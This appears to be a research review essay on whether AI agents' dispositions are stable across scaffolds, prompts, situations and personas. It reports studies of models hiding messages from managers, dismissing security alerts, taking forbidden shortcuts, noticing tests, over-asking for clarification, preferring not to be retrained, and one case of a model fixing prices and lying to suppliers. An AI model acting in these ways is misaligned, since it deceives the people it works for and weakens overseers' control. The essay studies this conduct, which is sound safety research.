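A scaffold that kept track of progress eliminated repeated submissions and nearly equalized the three models' success at finding items. It also moved searches on to pages the agent hadn't seen and could submit items the agent had already come across. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, success fell from 72% to 44% when the scaffold couldn't submit those items. The improvement therefore shows that record-keeping is useful, not that the agents became more persistent.

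Telling agents to keep records worked less well than having the scaffold keep them. Cai and colleagues told two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to keep a checklist of accepted items, rejected items and the number remaining. When asked for 100 items, each agent succeeded in three of nine tasks with or without the checklist. Reminders had similarly limited effects in *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where personal assistants handled unfinished matters over a simulated 60 days. A reminder could get an assistant to resume work, but the assistant still missed the deadline on later steps.

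### What travels with the weights

A model's weights appear to affect both how soon it tends to stop under given instructions and how strongly it responds to an instruction to continue. The retrained web agent is the clearest evidence for the first effect, and the differences between models on blocked repairs also support it. Zhang and colleagues add evidence from outside programming. Using the same scaffold, DeepSeek and Grok both found the main facts in time on 239 matters, but DeepSeek took effective action on 185 of them and Grok on 127. Follow-through also varied between runs. In 301 combinations of model and matter, the model understood the problem in time in all three runs, but in 119 of these it succeeded in only one or two runs.

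The scaffold determines whether the run ends when the model tries to stop, whether the agent has an acceptable way to hand over the job, and whether it keeps an accurate record of the remaining work. When a customer moves the model to another product, these features and the prompt's wording don't transfer, but the model's sensitivity to such wording does. In some scaffolds, the model has little opportunity to show its own tendency to stop. *Inside the Scaffold* notes that the scaffold drives the cycle of work in AutoCodeRover, a coding agent, whereas the model drives it in OpenHands.

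It is unknown whether models would rank the same on persistence if the scaffold changed. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives a reason not to assume that they would. It tested three models in each of four scaffolds, and one scaffold tripled the gap in success between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. However, that comparison used only 15 tasks, run once each, and measured success rather than persistence.

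A crossed experiment could answer this question by running every model under every combination of prompt and scaffold. The prompt would either include or omit an instruction to keep going, and the scaffold would either accept the model's first attempt to stop or send it back to work. The rest of the prompt would have to contain no hidden encouragement to persist. The tasks should include some that require recovering from an error, some where the first solution is good enough and some that the agent cannot complete, all matched to the model's abilities. With eight models, four combinations, 60 tasks and five runs of each, this would take 9,600 runs, about half as many as Chen and colleagues analysed.

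The experimenter should record when the agent first tries to stop, even if the scaffold makes it continue, because total running time also depends on the scaffold. In an invented example, model A tries to stop too early in 20% of runs without an instruction to continue and 10% with it. If model B's rates are 60% and 50%, A is more persistent either way, and the difference probably comes from the weights. If B's rates are 60% and 10%, A is more persistent only without the instruction, so a company that always includes it would have no reason to prefer A for its persistence.

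The experiment should also include versions of one model that were trained differently, since unrelated models differ in too many ways to show what caused a gap between them. Models trained specifically for long unsupervised work would be especially informative, because neither study by Lee and colleagues tested the effect of such training, and a model that already keeps working by default may hardly respond to a prompt to continue.

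## How much do scaffolds, prompts and settings change what an agent does?

Many things in an agent's surroundings besides an instruction to keep going can change its behaviour. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared a dozen of them using 628,653 runs of 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. In each workplace, the model could do something on its own initiative that people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message from a manager or dismissing a security alert. The researchers call this unsanctioned behaviour, and much of it was fairly mild.

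### Twelve factors at once

The experimenters varied 12 factors independently to separate their effects. They call six of them strategic because these affect whether the unsanctioned act would serve the model's goals, while the other six do not. The idea comes from the theory of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals will all have reason to avoid shutdown and gain resources.

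| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the system prompt gives the model a goal | Instructions not to act against people's wishes |
| Whether that goal conflicts with what people in the scenario want | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
| Whether the model faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether a person will review its actions | The amount of irrelevant material |
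| Whether the act would achieve its purpose | The date on which the scenario takes place |
| Whether people can read its reasoning | The tag the model should put around its reasoning |

They estimated the effects with a logistic regression,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂),

where p is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, b is a starting level for one model in one environment, and each c is the amount that a factor F adds or subtracts. The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds. A model that misbehaves in 20% of runs has odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. If threatening to replace it doubles the odds to 0.50, the rate rises to 33%, and the threat has an odds ratio of 2. The same odds ratio would take another model from 1% to about 2%. Odds ratios are more informative here than percentage points. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points, but the first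 multiplies the odds by about 5 and the second by less than 1.2.

Four factors had the largest effects: giving the model a goal, creating a conflict over that goal, telling the model not to act against people's wishes, and telling it to work independently or to consult. The first two were also the most consistent of the strategic factors. Of their clear effects on a model in an environment, 92% were increases in unsanctioned behaviour. The tag around the reasoning made very little difference, though one tag common in published safety tests had a small effect on the most capable models, which may have learned to associate it with being tested.

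A model's incentives (the strategic factors) and the wording of its instructions (the non-strategic factors) mattered about equally. The researchers measured how much each group improved the formula's predictions. The strategic factors' share of the improvement was slightly over half, and for most of the 17 models with enough data it was between 30% and 70%. Each group's share is the average of what it adds to an empty formula and what it adds to one that already contains the other group. Suppose the strategic factors improve the fit by 60 units on their own, the non-strategic factors by 50, and all twelve together by 100 (invented figures). The strategic factors then add 60 units to an empty formula and 50 to one that already contains the others, so their share is 55 out of 100.

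This share describes only how the effect of the situation divides between two kinds of factor. It does not compare the situation with the model, because the formula gives each model its own starting level before adding the effect of any factor. The list of factors is also incomplete. In a few combinations of model and environment, the researchers checked how much of the predictable variation they had captured, and it was about half on average, even with extra details of each scenario in the formula. Some of the rest probably comes from factors that matter only in combination.

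### Tuning a test until it works

The first versions of these environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers rewrote them until it appeared. Safety researchers often have to do this, but it can lead to an error that Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis, in which a tester tunes a setting until a behaviour appears and then treats that behaviour as evidence of a trait.

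In an invented example, a tester writes 20 versions of a scenario in which the model is threatened with replacement, and runs each version ten times. The true rate of misbehaviour is 5% in every version, with or without the threat. There is still an 83% chance that at least one version will produce misbehaviour in two or more of its ten runs. The tester keeps that version, deletes the threat to create a comparison, and runs the edited version. On average, the rate will fall from at least 20% to 5%. The fall occurs because the tester selected a version whose initial rate was high by chance, but it could be mistaken for evidence of a self-preservation motive.

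More runs would remove the luck but solve only part of the problem. A tester who chose a wording because it worked alongside the threat may have found a combination of sentences that confuses the model. Deleting the threat breaks that combination, but deleting another sentence might also break it.

Järviniemi and colleagues tried each rewrite on randomly chosen combinations of factors and randomly chosen models to avoid tuning the environments to one condition or one model. This reduced the risk only partly, because they still made the conditions they expected to cause trouble more common. For instance, three quarters of the runs included a conflict over goals. They trust their comparisons between conditions more than the rates, because the environments were designed to produce the behaviour and the rates may be different in ordinary use.

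The Claude 4.5 models also often wrote that they might be in a test, and a goal conflict made this somewhat more likely. A factor may therefore affect these models partly by making the scenario look artificial.

### Setting a tendency by prompt

Järviniemi and colleagues mostly used instructions that a real company might write. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead tested how far prompts written only to shift a tendency can shift it. They wrote system prompts at seven levels, from −3 to +3, for each of four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. Twelve models answered about 250 multiple-choice questions for each tendency. The questions were easy, so mistakes would mostly reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability. The researchers estimated the strength of the tendency from the pattern of right and wrong answers,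 using a formula with a lower and an upper limit in which θ stands for that strength.

The estimated strength of a tendency closely followed the level requested in the prompt. The correlation between the two was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency. This included all 12 models on colour, 11 on risk and 10 on answering beyond one's knowledge, but only four on seeking company. NVIDIA's Nemotron hardly followed the prompt on seeking company, with a correlation of 0.12, and GPT-4o reached only 0.60.

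This kind of correlation measures how consistently a model responds to the prompt, not how far it moves. A model that moved only from 0.1 to 0.7 in equal steps would still get a correlation of 1. Some of the seven prompts are also extreme, and milder ones would leave more room for models to differ.

Without any system prompt, the models differed considerably. Their estimated risk aversion ranged from −2.79 for Llama 3.2, a strong appetite for risk, to +1.10 for a small DeepSeek model. That 3.9-point range is well over half the distance between the most reckless and the most cautious prompt. The models also differed in how much they responded to the prompt. The instruction-following version of Qwen 3-4B had a correlation of 0.92 on risk, while the reasoning version had 0.41. Since the prompts were the same, this difference must come from the models, though it could reflect poor understanding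 of the prompts as well as resistance to them.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether describing tendencies this way helps predict results on benchmarks not designed to measure them, such as law-school and civil-service exams. They trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right from the abilities each question requires, then added ratings of the tendencies each question calls for. They measured the improvement by AUROC, the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. On benchmarks the program had not seen, the ratings raised AUROC by 0.019. This gain is small, though it appeared in 10 of 12 models and is unlikely to be due to chance. The ratings did not significantly improve predictions for new questions from familiar benchmarks. Exam questions mostly have one right answer and leave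 little room for tendencies, so the method could be more useful for long agent tasks.

### Changing only the scaffold

A scaffold can remove the differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes a task where an agent must fetch records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit the result. In the original scaffold, the software did all of this, including retrying after errors, and seven models, from Llama 3.3 70B to Claude Fable 5, submitted identical files in every run. When the researchers left these decisions to the models, four scored 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and the other two scored 0.

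In a longer series of 30 runs, GPT-4o always began by asking for page 0, although the service numbers its pages from 1. In 14 runs it eventually tried another page number, and all 14 succeeded. In the other 16 it repeated the failing request and then submitted an empty file. The error message wrongly suggested trying again, so the repetition was partly a response to the situation, but the same model in the same scaffold responded to that message in two different ways.

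The researchers also tried three models in the four scaffolds supplied with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. They changed only the scaffold. The table gives the share of 15 tasks that each agent completed.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
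| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's success rate fell from 0.667 to 0.400 when the scaffold changed. Its ranking against Haiku also depended on the scaffold. GPT-4o did better than Haiku in two scaffolds, tied with it in one and did worse in the fourth. Sonnet, the third model, was first or tied for first in all four.

These figures are too uncertain to support firm conclusions. The difference of 0.267 is four tasks out of 15, each agent attempted each task once, and none of the differences between scaffolds was statistically significant. When the researchers repeated Sonnet's run in the tool-calling scaffold without changing anything, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. They calculate that the scaffold accounts for 2.9% of the variance in results and the model for 0.8%, with nearly all the rest due to the tasks and chance. With so few runs, the model's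 true share could be larger than the scaffold's.

Also, the table measures success, not dispositions. A scaffold that accepts badly formatted commands will raise the success rate of a model that often writes them, without making the model more careful or persistent.

### An unpleasant smell before a moral question

Situationists in psychology often cite experiments in which something trivial, such as the smell of baking or the noise of a lawnmower, changes how people behave. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in language models in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They collected 30 short texts and 30 images unrelated to the moral question that follows. One pleasant text describes a leisurely breakfast, a neutral one describes untangling hair after a party, and an unpleasant one describes a foul-smelling drunk at a railway station.

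In the main experiment, four models read a text and then chose between two actions, one of which broke a common moral rule, such as the rule against deception. The table shows how likely they were, in 687 clear-cut scenarios, to choose the action that did not break the rule.

| Model | No added text | Pleasant text | Neutral text | Unpleasant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
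| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |

Llama's drop of about 30 percentage points is the study's most striking result, but about 20 of those points appear even with the neutral text about hair, and unpleasantness accounts for only the other nine or so. The researchers presented the two answers in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always picked the first answer would score 50%. Llama's score with the neutral text is what we would expect if the extra text made it choose by position in roughly 44% of the scenarios. Its drop may therefore reflect a small model's difficulty with longer prompts more than its morals.

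The models mostly kept their order. GPT-4.1 was highest and Llama lowest in every column and in 680 harder dilemmas. The exception was Qwen, which scored above Gemma with no text, pleasant text or neutral text but below it after an unpleasant text, in the harder dilemmas as well. On a third set of questions, about whether other people's actions were wrong, an unpleasant text raised Qwen's probability of answering "wrong" from 12% to 33%, and GPT-4.1's from 29% to 33%. Qwen seems to be particularly sensitive to unpleasant context across more than one kind of moral question, which fits an if-then profile.

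Shaw and colleagues conclude that their findings challenge the assumption that models have stable values. The answers of the three small models moved enough to reasonably support that conclusion, but those of GPT-4.1, the only large model, moved by about one point in the clear-cut scenarios. The study also measured choices between written options, not what agents do. Letting Qwen reason before answering weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it, which suggests that agents that reason at length would be less affected.

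### Closing off the permitted route

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking budget from another team without approval. Every task came in eight versions, and each model attempted each version three times in the same scaffold. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Each row of the table compares two versions that differ in one respect.

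| Change in the situation | Change in how often agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| The official procedure cannot complete the task | +15.7 points |
| The rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 points |
| The rules are vague about the shortcut | +4.8 points |
| The task is described as critical | 0.0 points |
| The critical task also has existential stakes | −0.5 points |
| A permitted shortcut no longer helps with the task | −7.6 points |

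The agents took the shortcut in 37 of 210 runs when the official procedure could not complete the task, compared with 4 of 210 when it could, an odds ratio of about 11. Dramatic language about the stakes had no such effect.

The last row seems to conflict with the results of Järviniemi and colleagues, who found that it made little difference whether an unsanctioned act would work. But in the last row the rules permitted the shortcut, so agents had no reason to take it except its usefulness. Järviniemi and colleagues also say that their clues about whether an act would work were often subtle, so the models may have missed them.

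The choice of model mattered about as much as the situation. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in 17.3% and 16.7% of runs, compared with 2.2% for the other eight models together. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The 14.8-point gap between the two Gemini models and the rest is almost exactly the effect of blocking the official procedure. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues singled out these two models after seeing the results, a milder version of the circular error, so luck may have enlarged the gap. But the Gemini models took the shortcut more often than the rest in all seven tasks, which is good evidence that something about them carries over from task to task, at least in one scaffold.

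It is less clear whether the models kept their order across the eight versions, because the researchers do not report rates for each model in each version. In a follow-up, they reran the blocked version with the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, rather than reuse earlier results that might have been skewed by chance. Pro took the shortcut in seven of nine runs and Flash in six. With a reminder to report obstacles rather than break the rules, Pro took it in none and Flash in four. With only nine runs each, the change of order could be chance. If it is real, reminders work better on one model than the other even though their averages are nearly identical, which a company would want to know before relying on reminders.

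### What a large effect leaves open

A trait theorist can accept that situations have large effects and still hold that models have stable dispositions. In the formula used by Järviniemi and colleagues, the starting level b can differ between models even when every sensitivity c is the same. As an invented example, suppose model A misbehaves in 2% of runs and model B in 20%, and a conflict over goals multiplies the odds by 4 for both. Their rates rise to 7.5% and 50%, so B is still the riskier model. The order changes only if the models' sensitivities differ enough. If the conflict multiplied A's odds by 60 and B's still by 4, A would reach 55% and overtake B.

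An average effect therefore cannot distinguish the trait view from the artifact view. The relevant test is whether models rank in the same order across environments, and the evidence from the published rates in the 11 environments is mixed. The 23 models' rates correlate at about 0.99 between two versions of one scenario, in which the model chooses which messages a chief executive sees. The correlation is about 0.81 between one of these versions and a different scenario, in which the model handles a company's email. That is much higher than the 0.3 to 0.4 typical of single acts in people, but the models' rates average over hundreds or thousands of runs, and models from the same developer tend to behave alike.

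In two other scenarios, by contrast, misbehavior rates correlate at about −0.27. In the first, the model could fail to send an email that its user had requested. In the second, it reviewed other agents' work and could recommend those agents despite signs of cheating. Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in 59% of runs in the first scenario and almost never in the second, whereas GPT-4o never misbehaved in the first but did so in 89% of runs in the second.

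"Unsanctioned behaviour" may be too broad a name for what happened in these two scenarios. The Claude models often failed to send the email because they stopped to ask the user for clarification, which is closer to excessive caution than to disobedience. In the review task, some models apparently misunderstood what they were supposed to do, and many of the highest rates belong to older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so those rates partly reflect ability. The low correlation between the two rates is strong evidence against a single trait of misbehaving, but weak evidence against narrower traits.

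Defenders of the trait view can also argue that a model's sensitivity to its situation is itself a disposition. Järviniemi and colleagues found that adding irrelevant material made Anthropic's models more likely to misbehave and Meta's less likely, while Google's hardly changed and OpenAI's varied. Averaging over all the models would hide these differences. In some cases, knowing which developer made a model is enough to predict the direction of the effect, and the trait view says this sort of prediction should be possible.

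A sensitivity counts as general only if it appears in several scenarios. For example, the most recent Claude models reacted especially strongly to goal conflicts, but the effect was largest in the unsent-email scenario, where asking for clarification was a reasonable response to a conflict.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest how one could test this. Each model would have a general sensitivity to each factor, and its sensitivity in a particular environment would vary around that value:

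c(model, environment) = S(model) + d(model, environment).

If S varies widely between models and the deviations d are small, a model's sensitivity in a few environments would predict its sensitivity in new ones. If the deviations are as large as the differences in S, a tester would have to measure sensitivity again for each new use. The 11 environments come from only six basic scenarios, and the researchers say precise estimates would require many more.

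## Do personas stay consistent across contexts?

A system prompt can give an agent a character as well as a job. A shop might tell its agent that it is Max, a cheerful sales assistant who loves hiking. If the prompt doesn't assign a character, the model presents its default persona, which the developer shaped in post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) calls this persona the Assistant and lists training methods that may produce it, such as imitation of curated conversations and rewards based on human feedback. According to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, developers who train for character want the model to have a stable base persona in every conversation.

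Researchers often study assigned personas instead of a model's default persona, because they can change them at will. These experiments test how well a model plays a part, which may reveal little about how it behaves when nobody assigns one. If a model told to be lazy keeps slipping into careful work, its assigned persona is inconsistent, but perhaps because its default persona is diligent and hard to suppress. Another model could keep up any assigned part and still behave erratically without one. The description of an assigned persona also stays in the context, where it can influence every reply, whereas the default persona has to come from the weights.

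### Does the trait belong to the model or to the character?

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a language model produces characters and has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions. A user asks the model to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, which shows that it had never settled on one.

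Shanahan and colleagues think that many characters are compatible with the text at the start of a conversation, and that each new line rules some of them out. On this view, a trait such as caution belongs to the character, and a different conversation can produce a character without it. An agent that skips a test early in a job might go on to play a careless programmer. Some evidence on goal drift fits this view. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal less steadily after a first phase of trading written by GPT-4o mini than after one it had written itself.

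However, Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models before post-training, and say it is unclear how well the idea applies afterwards. They also note that a model could commit itself to an object by writing it down in a hidden monologue. Many current agents write plans and notes, which could similarly commit them to a way of working. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory would narrow the gap between role play and authenticity.

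Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, accept much of the role-play view but see dispositions as more trait-like. They propose that post-training refines one of the many characters a model can simulate, the Assistant. If so, knowing the Assistant's character helps predict its behavior in untested situations. For example, because Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests, one can predict that it will also prefer not to be retrained to answer them.

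This is a good practical reply to the role-play view. If a model plays the same character in nearly every deployment, a customer can rely on the character's diligence without deciding whether it really belongs to the model. But the reply works only while the model stays in character. Marks and colleagues cite research in which emotional conversations drew models out of the Assistant character, and they are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the character explains.

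The best evidence Marks and colleagues give that a character's habits go together comes from training experiments. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also began to express a desire to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples had explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues infer that training changes the model's picture of the Assistant's character, and that this picture then affects unrelated behaviour. That would explain why one habit can help predict another, but it doesn't show that the character stays the same across contexts.

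### Assigned personas in five kinds of task

In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) tested whether assigned personas stay consistent across tasks. They gave five open models short descriptions such as "You are a character who is sad", covering happiness, occupation, personality and politics. Each model then answered questionnaires, wrote an essay and Facebook posts, and answered casual questions about topics such as music, with and without a follow-up exchange. GPT-4o judged which attributes the texts expressed, and its judgements agreed reasonably well with human annotators' (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68).

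They measured consistency by entropy,

H = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log n,

where P(x) is the share of replies that express attribute x and n is the number of possible attributes. H is 0 if every reply expresses the same attribute and 1 if the replies are evenly divided. A persona that comes across as happy in nine replies out of ten and sad in the other scores 0.47, so even occasional exceptions raise the score considerably.

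The table gives each task's average rank for consistency, from 1 (least consistent of the five tasks) to 5 (most consistent). The two columns are separate rankings, so their values can't be compared.

| Task | Attributes the prompt assigned | Other attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts | 4.10 | 4.25 |
| Questionnaires | 3.50 | 3.85 |
| Essay | 3.45 | 3.15 |
| Chat with a follow-up | 2.40 | 2.55 |
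| Chat with a single question | 1.55 | 1.20 |

The models were more consistent in the structured tasks than in open-ended chat. In chat, they did not express the assigned attributes significantly more consistently than attributes the prompt never mentioned, but the p-values were about 0.10, so there may still be a modest difference. A company that tests its agent's persona with a questionnaire could therefore overestimate how well the agent expresses that persona in conversation.

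Reusens and colleagues counted a neutral reply as inconsistent. When they read the chat replies, they found that political personas scored as inconsistent largely because the models had not expressed a political view at all. A question about music gives a persona little reason to mention politics, so the low scores in chat don't mean that the personas contradicted themselves.

The experiment also provides some evidence about default personas. Unless the prompt or a stereotype suggested otherwise, the models came across as happy, agreeable and conscientious. When the prompt gave Llama 3.3 70B only an occupation, its entropy for happiness was 0.05, about the same as when the prompt told it to be happy or sad (0.07). Models had more trouble playing antagonistic or unconscientious characters, as one would expect if the default persona persisted. The study judged only how the characters sounded,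 so it doesn't show whether this conscientious manner extends to tasks such as checking a spreadsheet.

### Telling a model that it has divorced

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) kept the questionnaire the same and changed the situation the model was told it was in. They tested four models and two agent frameworks in 12 scenarios. Six were places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six were life events, such as marriage or losing a job. They collected 39,240 personality records using a Big Five questionnaire with a maximum score of 60 per trait.

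Without a scenario, the models' personality scores hardly varied over five trials. Telling GPT-4o-mini that it had divorced lowered its extraversion by 10.3 points and raised its neuroticism by 11.6. The same scenario lowered Claude Sonnet 4's conscientiousness and agreeableness by more than 12 points each. Scenarios about a marriage or a new relationship raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's extraversion by up to 9.3 points.

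These shifts are large, but the divorce scenario works much like an assigned persona. A language model can't get divorced, so it can only answer by portraying a divorced person. Higher anxiety may simply make that portrayal accurate. The results therefore don't show that Claude's default persona would become less conscientious if a user mentioned a divorce while asking for help with a budget.

The two frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, both ran GPT-4o-mini. In several places, conscientiousness scores fell by nearly 20 points in AutoGen and by about 4 to 6 in CAMEL, compared with a typical fall of about 2 for GPT-4o-mini on its own. Since the model was the same, the scaffolds presumably caused the difference. Yu and colleagues describe AutoGen as unstable in task-related traits, but they only gave its agents a questionnaire and did not check whether the agents worked less carefully.

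The study also concludes that life events change models far more than people, often ten or more times as much. Its figures don't support this comparison well. Claude's published coefficient for divorce is 0.071, close to the human figure of 0.051. It is the smallest of Claude's six coefficients, even though the text reports some of its biggest shifts for that event.

GPT-4o-mini changed less when the prompt also specified a personality. With extraversion set high, a divorce scenario lowered the extraversion score by only 3.28 points. With neuroticism set low, scenarios raised the neuroticism score by at most about 6. An explicit description may keep a character more stable than post-training does, at least on a questionnaire, where the description practically determines the answers. This is another reason to treat assigned and default personas separately.

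### What earlier answers do

An agent's context soon fills with its own earlier output. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a simple version of this by giving seven models a 120-question personality test, both with each question in a fresh conversation and with all the earlier questions and answers in view.

Keeping the conversation history usually made the answers more repeatable. When the researchers changed the order of the answer options, GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer in all three runs to 45% of the questions without the history and 91% with it. The answers of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, sometimes became less repeatable. But the history also changed the personality profiles, most of all for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, so the more reliable test was measuring something different.

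Sandhan and colleagues tested which profile was more accurate by having the two GPT models play 32 fictional characters whose personalities people had rated. The history reduced GPT-4 Turbo's average error from 6.67 to 6.42. Random answers had an error of 8.21, so neither version was very accurate, and the improvement is too small to show which profile is better.

Sandhan and colleagues also falsified the history so that the model appeared to have chosen the neutral option, C, for every previous question. The models normally chose C only two or three times in the whole test. With the false history, the two GPT models chose it about 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. Sandhan and colleagues take the GPT models' partial resistance as a sign of an intrinsic personality, but it could also mean that these models are less likely to copy a pattern of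 letters, which has little to do with personality.

All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and the conversation history contained only the test. A conversation with a frustrated customer might affect a persona quite differently.

### When is a shift an adaptation?

People can behave differently at a funeral and at a party and still have a consistent personality. Whole Trait Theory accounts for this by treating a trait as a distribution of momentary states, and Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) apply the theory to language models in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*. They assigned agents a high or low level of one Big Five trait and had them talk to an agent without an assigned personality in four tasks: making small talk, disputing a refund, agreeing on which artworks to save from a fire, and comforting someone.

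On all 17 measures of word use, such as sentence length and the share of negative words, the difference between agents high and low in the trait had the same direction in every task, although its size varied. Extraverted agents wrote 3.4 more words per sentence than introverted ones in small talk but only 1.5 more in the refund dispute. This is rank-order consistency, though we would expect an agent told to be "talkative" to write longer sentences.

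What the agents decided was less orderly. The table shows how often they reached an agreement.

| Assigned trait | Refund dispute, high / low | Saving artworks, high / low |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0% / 0% | 90% / 50% |
| Conscientiousness | 10% / 0% | 50% / 60% |
| Extraversion | 10% / 20% | 80% / 40% |
| Agreeableness | 20% / 0% | 90% / 70% |
| Neuroticism | 0% / 10% | 90% / 30% |

For three of the five traits, the order reversed between the tasks. The rates are all multiples of 10%, so there may have been only ten conversations per condition. In that case, even a difference between 80% and 40% would arise by chance about 17% of the time. The results for agreeableness are more convincing because the agents' concessions are consistent with them. Agreeable agents eventually gave up more than 40% of the refund they first demanded, while disagreeable ones stayed below 10% for most of the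 dispute. Agreeable agents also changed their ranking of the artworks more than twice as much as disagreeable ones did.

Han, Kwon and Gratch conclude that the shifts between tasks were coherent adjustments to each situation rather than random fluctuations. They add that further work must establish whether the shifts are adaptive in the way people's are. But almost any result could be described as an adjustment. For example, this explanation doesn't predict whether extraverted agents will agree more or less often, because more agreement could be called sociable and less could be called assertive.

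A shift in behaviour that fails to recur when the same context returns would count against the adaptation view. Suppose an agent asks for approval before 70% of ordinary purchases and 30% of urgent ones (invented figures). If its rates on a new set of purchases are 68% and 33%, it responds to urgency in a regular way. If they are 35% and 66%, the shift is almost as large but in the opposite direction, and the first set would have misled anyone who used it to predict the second. The agent would then be inconsistent, even if each decision looks reasonable by itself. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) similarly says that a persona and a situation together should predict behaviour.

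When the tester returns a persona to an earlier kind of context, the wording should change, because the same weights produce the same distribution of replies to identical text, so even a meaningless quirk would recur. The second set of purchases should match the first in urgency, the feature that supposedly matters, and differ in everything else. It should also begin in a fresh conversation so that the first set is not part of the context. The tester should then subtract the average shift across all the agents, because a refund dispute that makes every agent sound angrier is not evidence about any one persona.

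Sandhan and colleagues come closest to such a test. They kept the history in context but changed the order of the questions, which should not matter. The two GPT models produced nearly the same profile each time, while the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed considerably. Han, Kwon and Gratch used only one type of negotiation, so they did not test whether each persona's shift would recur in another.

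A recurring shift would establish an if-then profile, but it might still serve no purpose. Gemini's switch to option C might well recur with every false history without being a useful adaptation. To show that a shift is adaptive, a researcher would also have to show that it helps the agent do what the situation requires.

### Personas in long tasks

Nearly all this evidence concerns how characters describe themselves or how they sound. *PTCBENCH* and *CAPE* measured personality only by questionnaire, though *PTCBENCH* also gave one model a set of reasoning problems. Reusens and colleagues added short texts, and Han, Kwon and Gratch added two short negotiations, the only tasks in which an agent's decisions affected the outcome. No agent in these four studies did a long task with tools, where a persona would have to stay consistent through hundreds of steps of code and error messages.

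Marks and colleagues mention a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business with instructions to maximise profits. It colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied to suppliers in negotiations. Someone who knew Claude only as a helpful assistant would probably not have predicted this. The model may have stopped acting as its default persona, or the instruction may have led it to play a ruthless trader. The Assistant's character may also have always included ruthlessness on behalf of whoever gives the instructions. To tell these explanations apart, a tester could have the model run several businesses, with and without the instruction to maximise profits, and check whether it lies only when given the instruction.

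## What inside a model could make a disposition stable?

We can find out how far a disposition extends by running the agent in many situations, or by finding out what produces the disposition. Suppose an agent has run the tests in 90% of its past coding jobs. If training made it treat unchecked work as unfinished, it should check spreadsheets too. If the words "pull request" simply prompt it to run a test command, it probably won't. Both explanations fit the record, so a customer who has only the record can't tell whether the agent will check a spreadsheet.

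A known cause supports a prediction about a new situation only if it will also be active there and produces the behaviour rather than merely accompanying it. If the trait is supposed to distinguish one model from another, the cause must also differ between them.

### Directions in a model's activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers, often dozens. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, usually thousands long. Researchers have found that some properties of a text, such as a sarcastic tone, correspond to a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers of the same length. Multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results shows how strongly the activations point that way.

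If a model's activations were only two numbers, (5, 10), and the direction were (0.6, 0.8), the projection of the activations onto the direction would be 5 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 11. A researcher can raise the projection by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering. Adding five times the direction would give (8, 14), with a projection of 16.

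If steering along a direction changes the model's behaviour, that direction can influence the behaviour but may not be what normally produces it. The evidence that it does is stronger if weakening the direction makes the behaviour disappear.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. To find one, a researcher tells the model to show a trait in some replies and to avoid it in others, then subtracts the average activations:

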